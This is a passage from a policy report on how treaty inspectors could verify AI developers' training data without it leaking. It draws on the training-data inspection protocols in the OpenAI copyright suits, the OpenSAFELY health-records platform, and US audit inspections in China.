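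Inspectors can also use sampling to check training methods, provided they sample each kind of data separately. If a developer mixed 50,000 reinforcement learning tasks into the 2 billion documents, a sample of 4,000 from the whole would miss them nine times out of ten. If the developer supplied the tasks as a separate set and 1 per cent of them taught AI research, a sample of 4,000 tasks would almost certainly include some of those. Inspectors could even read the whole set, which at 200 tokens a task would take about 500 hours, or little more than a week for ten people. The 2025 Chinese standard already requires separate samples for text, images, audio and video, and a treaty could require them for pre-training text, human ratings and reinforcement learning tasks.

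Even a random sample that contains no dangerous material sets an upper limit on how common such material is in the training data. The oversight body could use this to define "sufficient" access. It might require enough random documents to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one in 10,000 contains a listed hazard. This would take about 30,000 documents, none containing a listed hazard. A developer would then know in advance how much data it had to show.

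Inspectors need to test the trained model itself to assess how it will behave. The 2025 Chinese standard requires regular checks of models for backdoors in addition to its checks on data. Inspectors also need separate proof that the developer trained on the files it showed.

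## Lawyers inspecting OpenAI's training data

Outsiders have already searched the training data of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in American copyright suits. Authors and newspapers accuse OpenAI of training its models on their work without permission, and to prove it they had to look for their texts in the data. OpenAI did not want the data to leave its control, so the two sides agreed on inspection rules, called protocols. Judges approved these during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must show the other its relevant evidence.

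The first agreement came in Tremblay v. OpenAI, a California case whose plaintiffs include the novelist Paul Tremblay and the comedian Sarah Silverman. Their representatives could view the data in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices, on a computer without internet access. Futurism described this as the first time OpenAI had let outsiders see its training data. A magistrate judge had adopted the protocol by 1 October 2024, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

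Days later, Judge Ona Wang approved a similar protocol in New York for the New York Times and Daily News lawsuits. Its full text is public as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024).

### Inside the inspection room

The newspapers must give OpenAI five days' notice of an inspection and name each new inspector in writing five business days before that person's first visit. Inspectors may be lawyers or hired experts, and each must sign a non-disclosure agreement and be eligible to see material marked "attorneys' eyes only", a label normally used to keep one side's secrets from the other side's own staff. Before the first inspection, OpenAI sends a file that lists the contents of the data and explains how to search the data.

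On arrival, readers show government photo identification and sign a log with their times of entry and departure. They may not bring phones, cameras, computers or drives into the room, which is at OpenAI's offices or another secure place OpenAI chooses. The room contains a laptop that connects to the computer holding the data but to no unauthorized device. OpenAI's staff may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent recording, copying or transmission. OpenAI must also provide an unmonitored room nearby, with internet access, where the readers can talk.

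Inspectors can work from 8:30 a.m. to 5 p.m. on business days. If given notice, OpenAI must try to keep the data available to their programs around the clock, because a large search can take longer than a working day. OpenAI supplies software for viewing and searching the data. The newspapers can request other programs at their own expense with seven days' notice, and OpenAI may not unreasonably refuse.

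Readers take notes on a separate computer and copy them onto a storage device at the end of the day, under OpenAI's supervision. The notes may not contain any training data or be in code. They may contain the number of search hits, file sizes, match scores, and the names or categories of files.

To get a copy of a passage for use in court papers, a reader saves the passage in a folder called "Print Request", with the file name and line numbers. OpenAI then has seven business days to hand over a numbered electronic copy or object that the request is excessive or unjustified. If it objects, the two sides must confer within three business days, and if they still disagree, the newspapers can go to the judge.

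The visitors' log shows who was in the room and when, but not what they searched for or opened. Print requests leave an exact record, but only of passages that someone wanted to take away. A fuller log would expose the newspapers' legal strategy to OpenAI, and American law shields lawyers' preparatory work from their opponents. Treaty inspectors would have the same problem, because a developer needs a detailed log to trace a leak, but the inspectors would not want a developer they suspect to read it. One compromise is a sealed log that neither side can open without the other's consent or an arbitrator's order.

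### Similar rules for other developers

Other developers accepted nearly the same arrangement. Judge Wang approved a protocol for Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and co-defendant, in the *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025). Anthropic, the developer of Claude, agreed to one with a group of authors in Bartz v. Anthropic, and the two sides filed it as a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order* (2025).

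| | OpenAI, New York | Microsoft, New York | Anthropic, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Data used to train relevant models | Post-training data only | Training data and source code |
| Notice of a visit | 5 days | 5 days | 5 business days, after the first visit |
| Notice of a new reader | 5 business days | 5 business days | 3 days |
| Software | Suitable search tools, others on 7 days' notice | The same | Python with four named packages, others on 5 days' notice |
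| Explicitly allowed in notes | Statistics; names and categories of files | The same | Names and categories of files |
| Answer to a print request | 7 business days | 7 business days | 5 business days |

Microsoft's protocol covered only post-training data because the company said it had taken no part in other stages of training. The plaintiffs reserved the right to challenge this. Anthropic's protocol also let the two sides agree to move parts of the training data off site. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Hellerstein order re stipulated training data inspection protocol* (2025) reported that a judge issued an order in March 2025 on inspecting training data in a record company's suit against Udio, an AI music generator.

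The Californian court later went beyond inspection and ordered OpenAI to hand over a complete dataset called English Colang in its original form, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). The court kept the dataset's size and technical specifications secret and had the parties file a new security protocol under seal. Treaty inspectors, however, would need to know a dataset's size to check the declared FLOP.

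### Search results erased on OpenAI's machine

In November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers and experts were searching the data on two virtual machines (computers simulated in software on other computers) that OpenAI had provided. They had spent over 150 hours searching since 1 November, according to *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)*.

On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased all the programs and search results that the newspapers had stored on one of the machines, according to the newspapers' letter to Judge Wang, quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or the folder structure. Without these, according to the letter, the files could not be used to work out where OpenAI had used the newspapers' articles in building its models. *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times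 copyright lawsuit* (Wiggers, 2024) reports that the newspapers said they had to redo the work "from scratch".

The newspapers said they had no reason to believe the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI denied their account and blamed the Times for the technical problem that caused the erasure, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI blamed NYT for tech problem erasing evidence of copyright abuse*. The two sides then argued over whether OpenAI had deleted the results or only reformatted them, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (2024).

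It is unclear how many hours the newspapers lost. The 150-hour figure covers all their searching that month, not just the work stored on the erased machine. *NYT To OpenAI* (Karpan, 2024) put the loss at a week's worth of search results, while eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reported that the newspapers had to redo weeks of work.

Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the protocol had a weakness. The newspapers could take their notes home each evening, but not search results that contained training data. Those results stayed on equipment that OpenAI's engineers controlled, and the protocol did not require anyone to back them up. A second copy on an encrypted disk would solve this if the disk stayed in the developer's safe and only the inspectors had the key.

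Inspectors could also take home a fingerprint of each day's results, which would let them detect any later change but not restore lost files. The ban on coded notes would need an exception for these fingerprints. Because an inspector could disguise other information as a fingerprint, the developer's staff should calculate each one as well.

The delay in the lawsuit hurt the newspapers, but under the November draft a delay would hurt the developer. An extra week would cost the hospital group from the earlier example about $27,000 in idle chips, so the group would have good reason to keep the inspectors' machine working. Under the September draft, the same accident could help the hospital group, because 30 days' silence normally counts as approval.

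### What the searches found, and later orders

Most of what the lawyers saw remains confidential, but some totals became public on 4 September 2026 in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which asks the court to decide the news cases without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the news organizations are suing over more than 10.8 million works and that, according to OpenAI, their own experts contend the company trained on 6.3 million of them. OpenAI argues there is no evidence it copied the other 4.5 million.

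A search on this scale shows that outsiders can get useful results from a developer's data without taking it away. The case was unusually favourable, though, because the newspapers had the exact text of everything they wanted to find, which an inspector looking for dangerous material would not have.

Some of the most damaging evidence came from employees' messages and testimony. Yeni Şafak's *Microsoft staff warned of 'astonishing theft' in OpenAI training* describes an exchange in documents that became public on 17 September. An OpenAI employee described "a hack" to get around the Times's paywall, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied "ah nice". Article IV of the November draft would not require a developer to report messages like these.

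The New York court also ordered OpenAI to hand over records of what ChatGPT produced in conversations, which the plaintiffs wanted as evidence that it reproduces their work. In December 2025, Judge Wang ordered the release of about 20 million anonymized conversations. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but she found its anonymization and the case's existing protections sufficient, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text.

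In the authors' lawsuits against OpenAI in New York, which include one by the Authors Guild, the judge resolved a dispute by privately reading 20 documents that OpenAI had withheld or redacted as legally privileged. The plaintiffs reported that she found most of OpenAI's privilege claims without merit (Class Plaintiffs, 2025). An arbitrator with the same power could examine training data that a developer refused to show a foreign inspector, but Article IV of the draft agreement does not provide for one.

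By July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of 17 that includes the Times and the Daily News, had asked the court to penalize OpenAI, claiming it had concealed for two years that it could search the data. They based the claim on the second deposition, or sworn questioning, of Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee. According to the filing quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026), the court had ordered him to testify again because he was unprepared the first time and OpenAI had obstructed the questioning.

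An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused The New York Times of trying to invade users' privacy (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In August, OpenAI told the court that it had not misrepresented its ability to search for copyrighted material (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). There is no known public ruling on the sanctions request.

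Whoever is right, a secure room is much less useful if the developer has better search tools than the ones it provides there. Treaty inspectors could require a developer to declare its search tools, then test them on documents the inspectors had already found by hand. If a tool missed those documents, the inspectors would know not to rely on it.

### What a ban on copying cannot stop

Each measure in the New York protocol closes some routes out of the room and leaves others open:

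| Measure | What it helps to prevent | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated computer | Sending files over the internet | Anything a reader writes down or remembers |
| Ban on phones, cameras and drives | Photographs of the screen and bulk copies | Notes and memory |
| Watching through a window | Use of a hidden device | Information in permitted notes |
| Ban on data or code in notes | Word-for-word and disguised copies | File sizes, hit counts and categories |
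| Approval of software | Programs that secretly store or send data | The results of permitted searches |
| Print requests | Removal of large amounts of text | The excerpts that OpenAI or the judge allows |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Open disclosure to others | Private use of what the reader remembers |

The physical measures protect large files well. A reader who ignored the rules and typed 40 words a minute for a full inspection day would copy about 20,000 words. At that rate, copying the example run's data would take about 200,000 years. Copying even the 50,000 mathematics problems from the earlier example would take a year of daily visits, but someone could copy a short scoring program in an afternoon.

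Protecting the mixture of sources is much harder. Suppose the example run's data is in three folders: 4.8 terabytes of web pages, 2 terabytes of code and 1.2 terabytes of books. The New York protocol lets a reader write down those sizes, and dividing each by the total gives a mixture of 60, 25 and 15 per cent. The reader can take the notes home, and only the confidentiality rules prevent the mixture from reaching a competitor.

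A ban on recording file sizes would not help much, because readers could memorize them. There are about 5 × 10^14 ways to divide a hundred whole percentage points among twelve sources (111! / (11! × 100!)), so memorizing one of these mixtures is about as hard as memorizing a fifteen-digit number, plus the names of the sources.

The court relies on the threat of punishment to stop people who inspect the data from disclosing what they remember. A judge can fine someone who breaks a confidentiality order or hold them in contempt, and a lawyer could also lose the right to practise. In patent cases, judges sometimes temporarily bar lawyers who have seen an opponent's technical secrets from drafting related patents, because people cannot choose to forget what they know. The New York inspection protocol has no equivalent restriction on experts who later advise an AI company.

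These penalties also work only if someone discovers the leak. If a competitor started using more code and fewer web pages, OpenAI could not easily tell whether someone had leaked its recipe or the competitor had run its own experiments. The risk is reduced because newspapers do not compete with OpenAI in training large language models and would gain little from its recipe.

### When the inspector works for a rival state

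An American or Chinese inspector under the November draft would work for a government whose companies do train such models. The inspector might be promoted for a disclosure that could end a New York lawyer's career. Arms control treaties usually protect inspectors from prosecution in the countries they visit, and their own government would be unlikely to punish them for passing on something useful. If the inspected country complained to the Executive Council, the inspector's government could veto any finding.

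The inspected country could still expel the inspector, but it would need a reason to suspect that particular person, and memorizing the data mixture leaves no evidence.

The November draft's ban on taking out data or storage devices would therefore protect a hospital's archive much better than an AI company's mixture. Limiting what inspectors can learn would protect the mixture better. Hiding the folder sizes is not enough, because a random sample of documents also reveals the mixture.

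One solution is for inspectors to draw the same number of documents from every source. If fewer than one document in 10,000 is dangerous in each source, the same is true of the whole dataset, whatever the proportions of the sources. Inspectors could confirm this without learning those proportions, provided that the developer declared all its sources and hid the size of each one.

The drawback is that inspectors would have to read much more. With eight sources of unknown size, they would need to sample 30,000 documents, the number used earlier, from each source, or 240,000 in total. At the reading speed assumed earlier, this would take ten people about thirty weeks instead of four.

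Some developers might accept that delay to protect their mixture, but the inspectors would still learn which eight sources the developers used. Hiding the sources too would require a program to read the documents in place of the inspectors, and someone to check the program's results before they left the room.

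## Health-record research without handing over the records

Medical researchers in England already use OpenSAFELY, a platform that runs their code on family doctors' records and returns tables and graphs, but never the records themselves. The Bennett Institute, a data-science centre at the University of Oxford, built it during the COVID-19 pandemic. NHS England, which oversees the state health service, approves each project. The records stay in the data centres of TPP and Optum, the two largest suppliers of record software to English practices.

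Earlier plans would have gathered the records in a central database and sent copies to many places. Three million people opted out, according to the Bennett Institute (2025). The British Medical Association, the Royal College of General Practitioners and the privacy group medConfidential objected to such plans but support OpenSAFELY.

### One study from approval to publication

Since January 2024, English pharmacists have been able to treat seven common conditions, such as earache and sore throat, under a scheme called Pharmacy First. Researchers wanted to know what doctors' records contained about these consultations. OpenSAFELY's *Analysis of the 'Pharmacy First' element in the plan to restore access* gives the study's approval date, 18 September 2024, its leader and its purpose.

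The researchers wrote their code on their own computers and tested it on dummy data, which has the same structure as the real records but random contents. Because they had not seen any patient's record, their code could not contain a patient's details, so OpenSAFELY could publish it safely.

They then submitted the code to run in TPP's data centre. OpenSAFELY's public *Job request* for one of these runs lists the researcher, Milan Wiedemann, the exact version of the code, and the running time of 10 hours and 38 minutes. The code produced two sets of summary figures, which approved researchers could view, and a file on the study population, which researchers could run more code on but never open.

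Researchers view their summary figures inside the secure environment. Under the agreement OpenSAFELY users sign, they must do this from within the UK and may not copy or write down anything about the data. They may discuss unreleased results by phone, but only if each is logged in separately. The New York protocol was looser, since it let the newspapers' lawyers take notes home.

To publish a figure, a researcher must explain what it shows and get approval from two trained output checkers, who look for anything that could identify a patient. The checkers have handled most requests in under seven days, and most checks take less than 30 minutes, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025). OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* also prohibits results that identify a doctor or a practice, and users who repeatedly ask for forbidden results may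 lose access.

Kingsley, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *Recording of Pharmacy First consultations in general practice records in England*, reported 402,165 consultations for 340,710 patients, out of 26,142,380 people registered. They found a serious gap in the records without opening any of them. By January 2025, only 36.3 per cent of the recorded consultations included a condition or a medication.

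### Why small numbers stay inside

All three of those totals are multiples of five. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* tells researchers to remove any count of 7 or fewer and round the rest to the nearest 5. When the limit was 5, a published 5 revealed that the true count was 6 or 7, because rounding turns every count from 3 to 7 into a 5 and researchers had already removed the 3s, 4s and 5s. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* (2023) raised the limit to 7 to prevent this.

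Rounding also makes it harder to learn about individuals by subtracting one table from another. Suppose one table shows 8 people aged 21 to 30 with heart disease, and another shows 7 men of that age with it. Anyone with both tables can work out that one woman of that age has the disease. The current rule rounds the 8 to 10 and removes the 7. A researcher who reruns a study with one extra diagnosis code could expose patients in the same way, and may have to wait until enough people have changed medical practices.

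Other health services set the limit slightly higher. NHS England's *Output your results* tells users of a separate secure environment to suppress counts below 10, and Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service applies the same limit (HBS, 2026).

A treaty could not simply copy these rules, because they would hide findings that inspectors need and release ones that developers want to protect. If a program found three recipes for nerve agents in the example run's 2 billion documents, the small-count rule would remove that count from the results. It would still release the finding that a quarter of the documents are computer code, which is part of the data mixture the developer keeps secret.

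Each kind of result would need its own rule for what inspectors may receive. They could receive exact counts of listed hazards and rounded counts of patients, but only a pass or fail on whether hazards in each source stay below a limit. More complex results are harder to judge. Safe Researcher Training (2025), course material for users of confidential data, describes disclosure control for AI and machine learning as a developing area, so an inspector who wanted to take away a classifier trained on patients' records would have little established practice to rely on.

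### The Five Safes

OpenSAFELY follows the Five Safes, a framework that many government bodies use to plan access to confidential data. It consists of five questions, which could also be asked about an inspection:

| | Question | Pharmacy First study | Inspection of the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | NHS England approved a stated purpose | Inspectors check only what the treaty lists |
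| Safe people | Can the users be trusted? | Trained researchers, whose employer may face unlimited liability | Officials, possibly from a rival state |
| Safe settings | Does the place of access limit misuse? | TPP's data centre | The training facility |
| Safe data | Could the data itself expose someone? | Pseudonyms replace names and numbers | The hospital can remove names, but rare diagnoses remain |
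| Safe outputs | Could the results expose someone? | Two checkers and the small-count rule | A separate rule for each kind of result |

Protections in one row can make up for a weakness in another. OpenSAFELY's developers put little trust in pseudonyms, because someone browsing the records could find a celebrity's entry by searching for facts reported in the press, so they rely more on controls on the setting and the outputs. Treaty inspections by a rival state would be weakest on "safe people", so the setting and the outputs are the natural places to add protection there too.

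*OpenSAFELY*, a peer-reviewed paper on the platform, explains that researchers in other environments usually work directly on the data through a remote desktop. They cannot download the data, but they can read and remember it. Researchers who can only submit a program get back only what they thought to ask for. This protects the data's owner, but the researchers may miss something they would have noticed by browsing.

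At a 2023 meeting of specialists in secure research computing, a participant said that patients' records are messy and that researchers need to see individual entries to judge their quality (RSE TRE Community, *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes*, 2023). The Pharmacy First researchers solved part of this problem by using remote code to measure missing information, but they knew in advance which fields to count. An inspector looking for dangerous material in training data often would not know what form it took.

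Inspectors could combine the two methods for the Canadian hospital group from the earlier example. They could read a random sample of its public text themselves and send programs to search its patients' records. If a program flagged a record, one of the group's doctors could read it with a doctor chosen by the oversight body. The inspectors would learn whether the record was hazardous without learning whose it was.

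### Scale and objections

By spring 2026, analysts at 30 organizations had used OpenSAFELY on more than 200 projects. In February it opened to research unrelated to COVID-19, in a pilot scheduled to run until 31 March 2027. NHS England's *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform* lists an annual fee of £25,000, which is modest compared with the cost of a training run over $100,000.

The platform's builders wrote much of the published evidence about it. NHS England had planned to discuss an evaluation of the pilot with doctors' representatives in September 2026. Over 200 projects show that remote analysis is practical on a national scale, but they are weaker evidence that the checks would stop a determined thief, because researchers who want to publish have little reason to smuggle data out.

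Access has also been incomplete. General practices have a legal duty to open their records to the pilot, according to Londonwide LMCs' *OpenSAFELY data extraction requirements*, but notes from a January meeting, published by OpenSAFELY (2026), show that just over 80 per cent had agreed to activate it. That month, research access to Optum's records was closed while Optum and NHS England settled who would pay. This was a large loss, since Optum, then called EMIS, had supplied the records of 35.2 million patients for *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on antipsychotic prescribing*, compared with 24.8 million from TPP.

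TPP's records alone also cover England's regions unevenly. *Disparities in the use of remote general practice consultations* reports that they include 91 per cent of people in the East of England but 19 per cent in London, although the patients resemble the whole population in age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation. A developer with two data centres could distort an inspection in the same way by closing one to inspectors in a dispute over a bill, so a treaty should settle who pays before inspectors arrive.

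Some patients have a complaint about how OpenSAFELY handled consent. When it moved to a new legal basis in June 2023, it began excluding the data of people who had opted out, but only from new projects. A further 97 projects were already under way and could continue using data that might include those people's records.

### Scaling the log to the data

OpenSAFELY keeps permanent public records of the code researchers run on patients' data, who submitted it and when, and of the results released. Its *Event log* lists both failed and successful jobs. These detailed records can be public because the code, unlike a log of passages an inspector has read, contains no patient's details.

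The table below is an illustration, built from the New York protocol and OpenSAFELY, of how an oversight body might make logging "appropriate to the data's sensitivity", as the draft agreement requires, if the example run used four kinds of data:

| Data | Who may look | What the log records | Who countersigns | How long the log is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Any accredited inspector, on the developer's machine | Name, time and files opened | An employee of the developer | 5 years after training |
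| Licensed text | Named inspectors who have signed a confidentiality agreement | The same, plus every search and every excerpt taken away | The developer and the oversight body | 10 years after training |
| Personal records | No inspector; they submit programs | Requester, program version, time and every result released | Two output checkers and a body that speaks for doctors or patients | Permanently |
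| Classified data | Only the owner state's cleared staff, who run the inspectors' programs | Every action at the machine and every pass or fail released | One official from each side | Permanently, on site, in a safe with two locks |

The first two rows extend the visitors' log and print requests that OpenAI and the newspapers agreed on. The third follows OpenSAFELY and is the only row whose retention period comes from existing practice. The 5- and 10-year periods are guesses at how long a dispute might take to surface. The last row borrows the idea of remote programs but has no direct precedent in either system, and a ministry might refuse even that.

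OpenSAFELY already provides a model for countersigning by doctors. At a meeting in August 2026, representatives of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners reviewed four applications to use it and supported all of them, according to NHS England's *Profession Advisory Group (PAG)* (2026). They asked for confirmation of why a bowel cancer study would leave out patients who had opted out. One representative declared a link with the university behind that study. A countersigner for the hospital's records should likewise have to declare any links with AI companies.

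### Making the log tamper-evident

A log kept on the developer's machine is worth little if the developer can quietly edit it. One solution is to chain the entries with hashes, the short fingerprints that change completely when a file changes. Each new entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it. In this sample, the fingerprints are invented and shortened to eight characters:

| Entry | Event | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint of this entry |
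|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:12, inspector A opens file 4,117 | 00000000 | 7c1e90ab |
| 2 | 09:40, inspector A runs program 6 on all files; it flags 14 documents | 7c1e90ab | e25b03d4 |
| 3 | 16:55, both checkers release the result of program 6 | e25b03d4 | 91fa6c28 |

If someone later changes "14 documents" to "4 documents", entry 2 gets a new fingerprint, which no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. The forger can recalculate entry 3, but that changes entry 3's fingerprint too. If the inspectors took the fingerprint 91fa6c28 home that evening, they will see that the log has changed. Deleting or reordering entries has the same effect.

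Each entry should also contain a long random number, as a commitment to a short secret does, because a log's standard wording is easy to guess.

OpenSAFELY's job records get part of this protection from Git, the software that stores the researchers' code. Git calculates each version's fingerprint partly from the previous version's fingerprint. Changing the code behind Wiedemann's job would produce a fingerprint that differs from the one in the public record.

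A chain cannot show an event that nobody entered, so the machine should write the entries automatically. Both sides should also compare the day's list with their own notes before they sign the last fingerprint.

### What the log gives away

In health research, a log that shows what researchers are looking for does little harm. OpenSAFELY's *Logs* showed in June 2026 that researchers at the Bennett Institute were studying inequalities in winter pressures on general practices, and no patient could use that knowledge to evade the study. But an AI developer who saw inspectors searching for tasks that speed up AI research could remove such tasks from its next dataset. The search might also expose an employee whose tip had prompted it.

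Delayed disclosure would help with a single run. OpenSAFELY lets researchers keep their code private while they develop an analysis, for up to 12 months after they first run it on real records. Inspectors could likewise give the developer the chain of fingerprints at once and the log entries a year later, with an arbitrator able to open the entries sooner if something leaked. But a developer could finish thirteen runs the size of the example in that year. The delay would also work only if the developer couldn't read the inspectors' programs while they ran on its machine, which requires special hardware or a machine that both sides trust.

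Decoy queries hide the real search among others. If inspectors submit one real search and nine equally plausible decoys, the developer has a one in ten chance of guessing which is real. Decoys add almost no work when the searches are for exact phrases, because a program can look for thousands of phrases in a single nine-hour pass through the data. Classifiers require more computing. Running ten classifiers on the example run's data would occupy the developer's 64 chips for about 43 hours, at a rental cost of about $7,000.

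Decoys hide a real search less well when it is repeated. If the inspectors return for the next run with the same real search and nine new decoys, only the real search appears on both lists. Decoys also give a dishonest inspector an excuse to look at more of the data, since the inspector can pass off a search for a trade secret as a decoy.

A standard list of searches would avoid both problems. The two sides could agree on several hundred in advance, and inspectors could run all of them on every developer's data. The developer would know the limit of what the searches could reveal, and logging them would not expose any particular suspicion. Only follow-up searches would still show what inspectors suspected, so those are the log entries worth sealing.

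## US inspectors and Chinese audit papers

American audit inspectors have had to work across a border, unlike the newspapers' lawyers and the health researchers, who answered to courts and authorities in their own countries. The Chinese government regarded the audit papers as possible state secrets and refused the inspectors full access for more than a decade. It conceded in 2022, when about 200 Chinese companies were at risk of being removed from US stock exchanges.

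A company that sells shares to the American public must have an outside auditor check its accounts. The auditor's working papers record what it checked, what evidence it saw and how it reached its opinion, so they can contain contracts, bank statements and customers' details. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors, which it now does in more than 50 jurisdictions.

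### More than a decade of refusals

In 2009 China's stock market regulator, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), limited American access to audit papers, citing national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). The PCAOB signed a memorandum with China's finance ministry in 2013 and began a pilot inspection programme in 2016. It soon judged that China was not allowing enough access, and the programme stalled. DLA Piper (2022), a law firm, lists state secrets laws among the reasons Chinese authorities gave for limiting access.

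Chinese authorities also invoked sovereignty, insisting that the PCAOB could see audit papers only under an agreement between regulators. But in 2021 the PCAOB complained that they kept taking positions that prevented the regulators from reaching such an agreement or carrying it out. By then the board had agreements with more than 20 other foreign authorities, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*. Many other governments could evidently accept foreign inspectors on some terms.

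### The trading ban

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 created a penalty for refusing inspections. The PCAOB decides whether a foreign government is preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, then identifies the companies that use those firms. If the PCAOB finds obstruction for a set number of years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in those companies' shares.

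Congress originally set the period of refusal at three years. The PCAOB made its first findings against mainland China and Hong Kong in 2021, so a ban could have begun in 2024. In September 2022, the Congressional Research Service reported that a bill to allow a ban one year earlier had passed the Senate but not the House. Congress then cut the period to two years in a spending law, the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, which the president signed on 29 December 2022.

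The refusal came from the Chinese government, so the ban would hurt companies that might have been willing to open their auditors' papers. Their shares were worth about $1.3 trillion in 2022, roughly 2.5 per cent of the US market. China was steering companies towards its own exchanges, but the US market was 2.6 times the size of the Chinese and Hong Kong markets combined, so Chinese companies could not easily have raised as much money elsewhere.

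### Two accounts of one agreement

The PCAOB, the CSRC and the Chinese finance ministry signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. The SEC has not published the text, reportedly because China asked it not to. Each side described the terms in its own statements, which the Congressional Research Service compared:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of audits | The PCAOB alone chooses | The two sides communicate thoroughly to plan inspections |
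| Working papers | Inspectors see everything, without redactions | Chinese officials obtain all materials and hand them over |
| Interviews | Direct access to all staff of the selected audit firms | Chinese officials take part |
| Sensitive data | Inspectors may view it under a special procedure | The two regulators must agree on its use and protection |
| Passing on information | The PCAOB can send anything to the SEC | Chinese data laws govern access and transfer |
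| Place | On-site inspections of mainland and Hong Kong firms | The PCAOB must work from Hong Kong |

The accounts differ most on who chooses the audits to inspect. CFO Brew's *The US and China say they've reached agreement on audits* (2022) pointed out that the PCAOB claimed "sole discretion", while the CSRC said the two sides would "communicate and coordinate in advance". Both could be true if the PCAOB picked the audits and then told Chinese officials which papers to fetch. But a government that fetches the papers learns what interests the inspectors and could remove something before handing them over.

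The view-only procedure covers what the agreement calls Restricted Data, which includes information that identifies individuals. Inspectors examine this data privately and do not normally take a copy. But according to the SEC's *China SOP Fact Sheet*, the PCAOB may keep Restricted Data if it needs the data to support its findings, and may pass it to the SEC for use in enforcement. SEC chair Gensler (2022) noted in *Statement by Chair Gensler on Agreement Governing Inspections and Investigations* that the PCAOB had used view-only procedures in other jurisdictions before.

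State secrets were harder to settle. The SEC maintained that the agreement did not allow anyone to withhold or redact information in audit papers "for any reason". When asked how it would treat sensitive information, the CSRC referred to planned changes in China's confidentiality rules for companies listing abroad, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Such rules can apply before an audit begins. If a company never shows its auditor a secret, the audit papers won't contain it and nobody has to redact it.

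### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB had said beforehand that complete access meant it could choose which firms, audits and suspected violations to examine without Chinese input, see complete audit papers and keep what it needed, and question everyone involved in an audit. Its *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement called the signing "only a first step", since the board would still have to see whether China kept to these terms.

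The PCAOB sent 32 people to Hong Kong, according to Winston & Strawn's *PCAOB Resets the Clock on Delisting for China-Based Companies*, and they worked there for nine weeks between September and November 2022. They inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. Neither firm learned that the board had chosen it until after the agreement was signed.

The inspectors deliberately chose audits of the kinds that China had previously withheld, including audits of large state-owned companies and of companies in sensitive industries. They began with five audits. They later added two more, one at each firm, to cover work where the firm had done only part of an audit for another auditor. They added an eighth after one of the firms disclosed new information on the first day.

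The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the results reports that inspectors read thousands of pages and that Chinese authorities did not withhold or redact anything. The authorities arranged every interview the inspectors asked for. To test whether it could keep documents, the PCAOB demanded copies halfway through the fieldwork and again at the end, and received both batches on time.

On 15 December 2022 the board withdrew its findings against China and Hong Kong, which reset the count towards a ban. The inspectors had found many possible deficiencies in the audits, about as many as in first inspections elsewhere. Gensler stressed that the decision concerned only access, not the quality of the audits.

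This was a demanding test, but the PCAOB judged the result itself and published the only detailed account. The board looked at eight audits by two firms, at a time when more than 30 Chinese firms audited companies listed in the United States. Both firms belonged to international networks with a great deal of American business to lose, so their cooperation is weak evidence that smaller local firms would cooperate.

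### Inspections since 2022

The access led to penalties. In *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*, Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, said that two cases against PwC came directly from the 2022 inspections. Inspections of smaller firms followed. A September 2025 report found deficiencies in every audit the PCAOB reviewed at Zhen Hui, a Hong Kong firm, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues First Enforcement Order Since January*. The PCAOB later sanctioned the firm, which had skipped a required quality review on all six of its audits of listed companies.

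In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that Chinese auditors would be "one of the main issues" for the PCAOB's new leaders, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). He said the new leaders would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, according to Roland's *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026).

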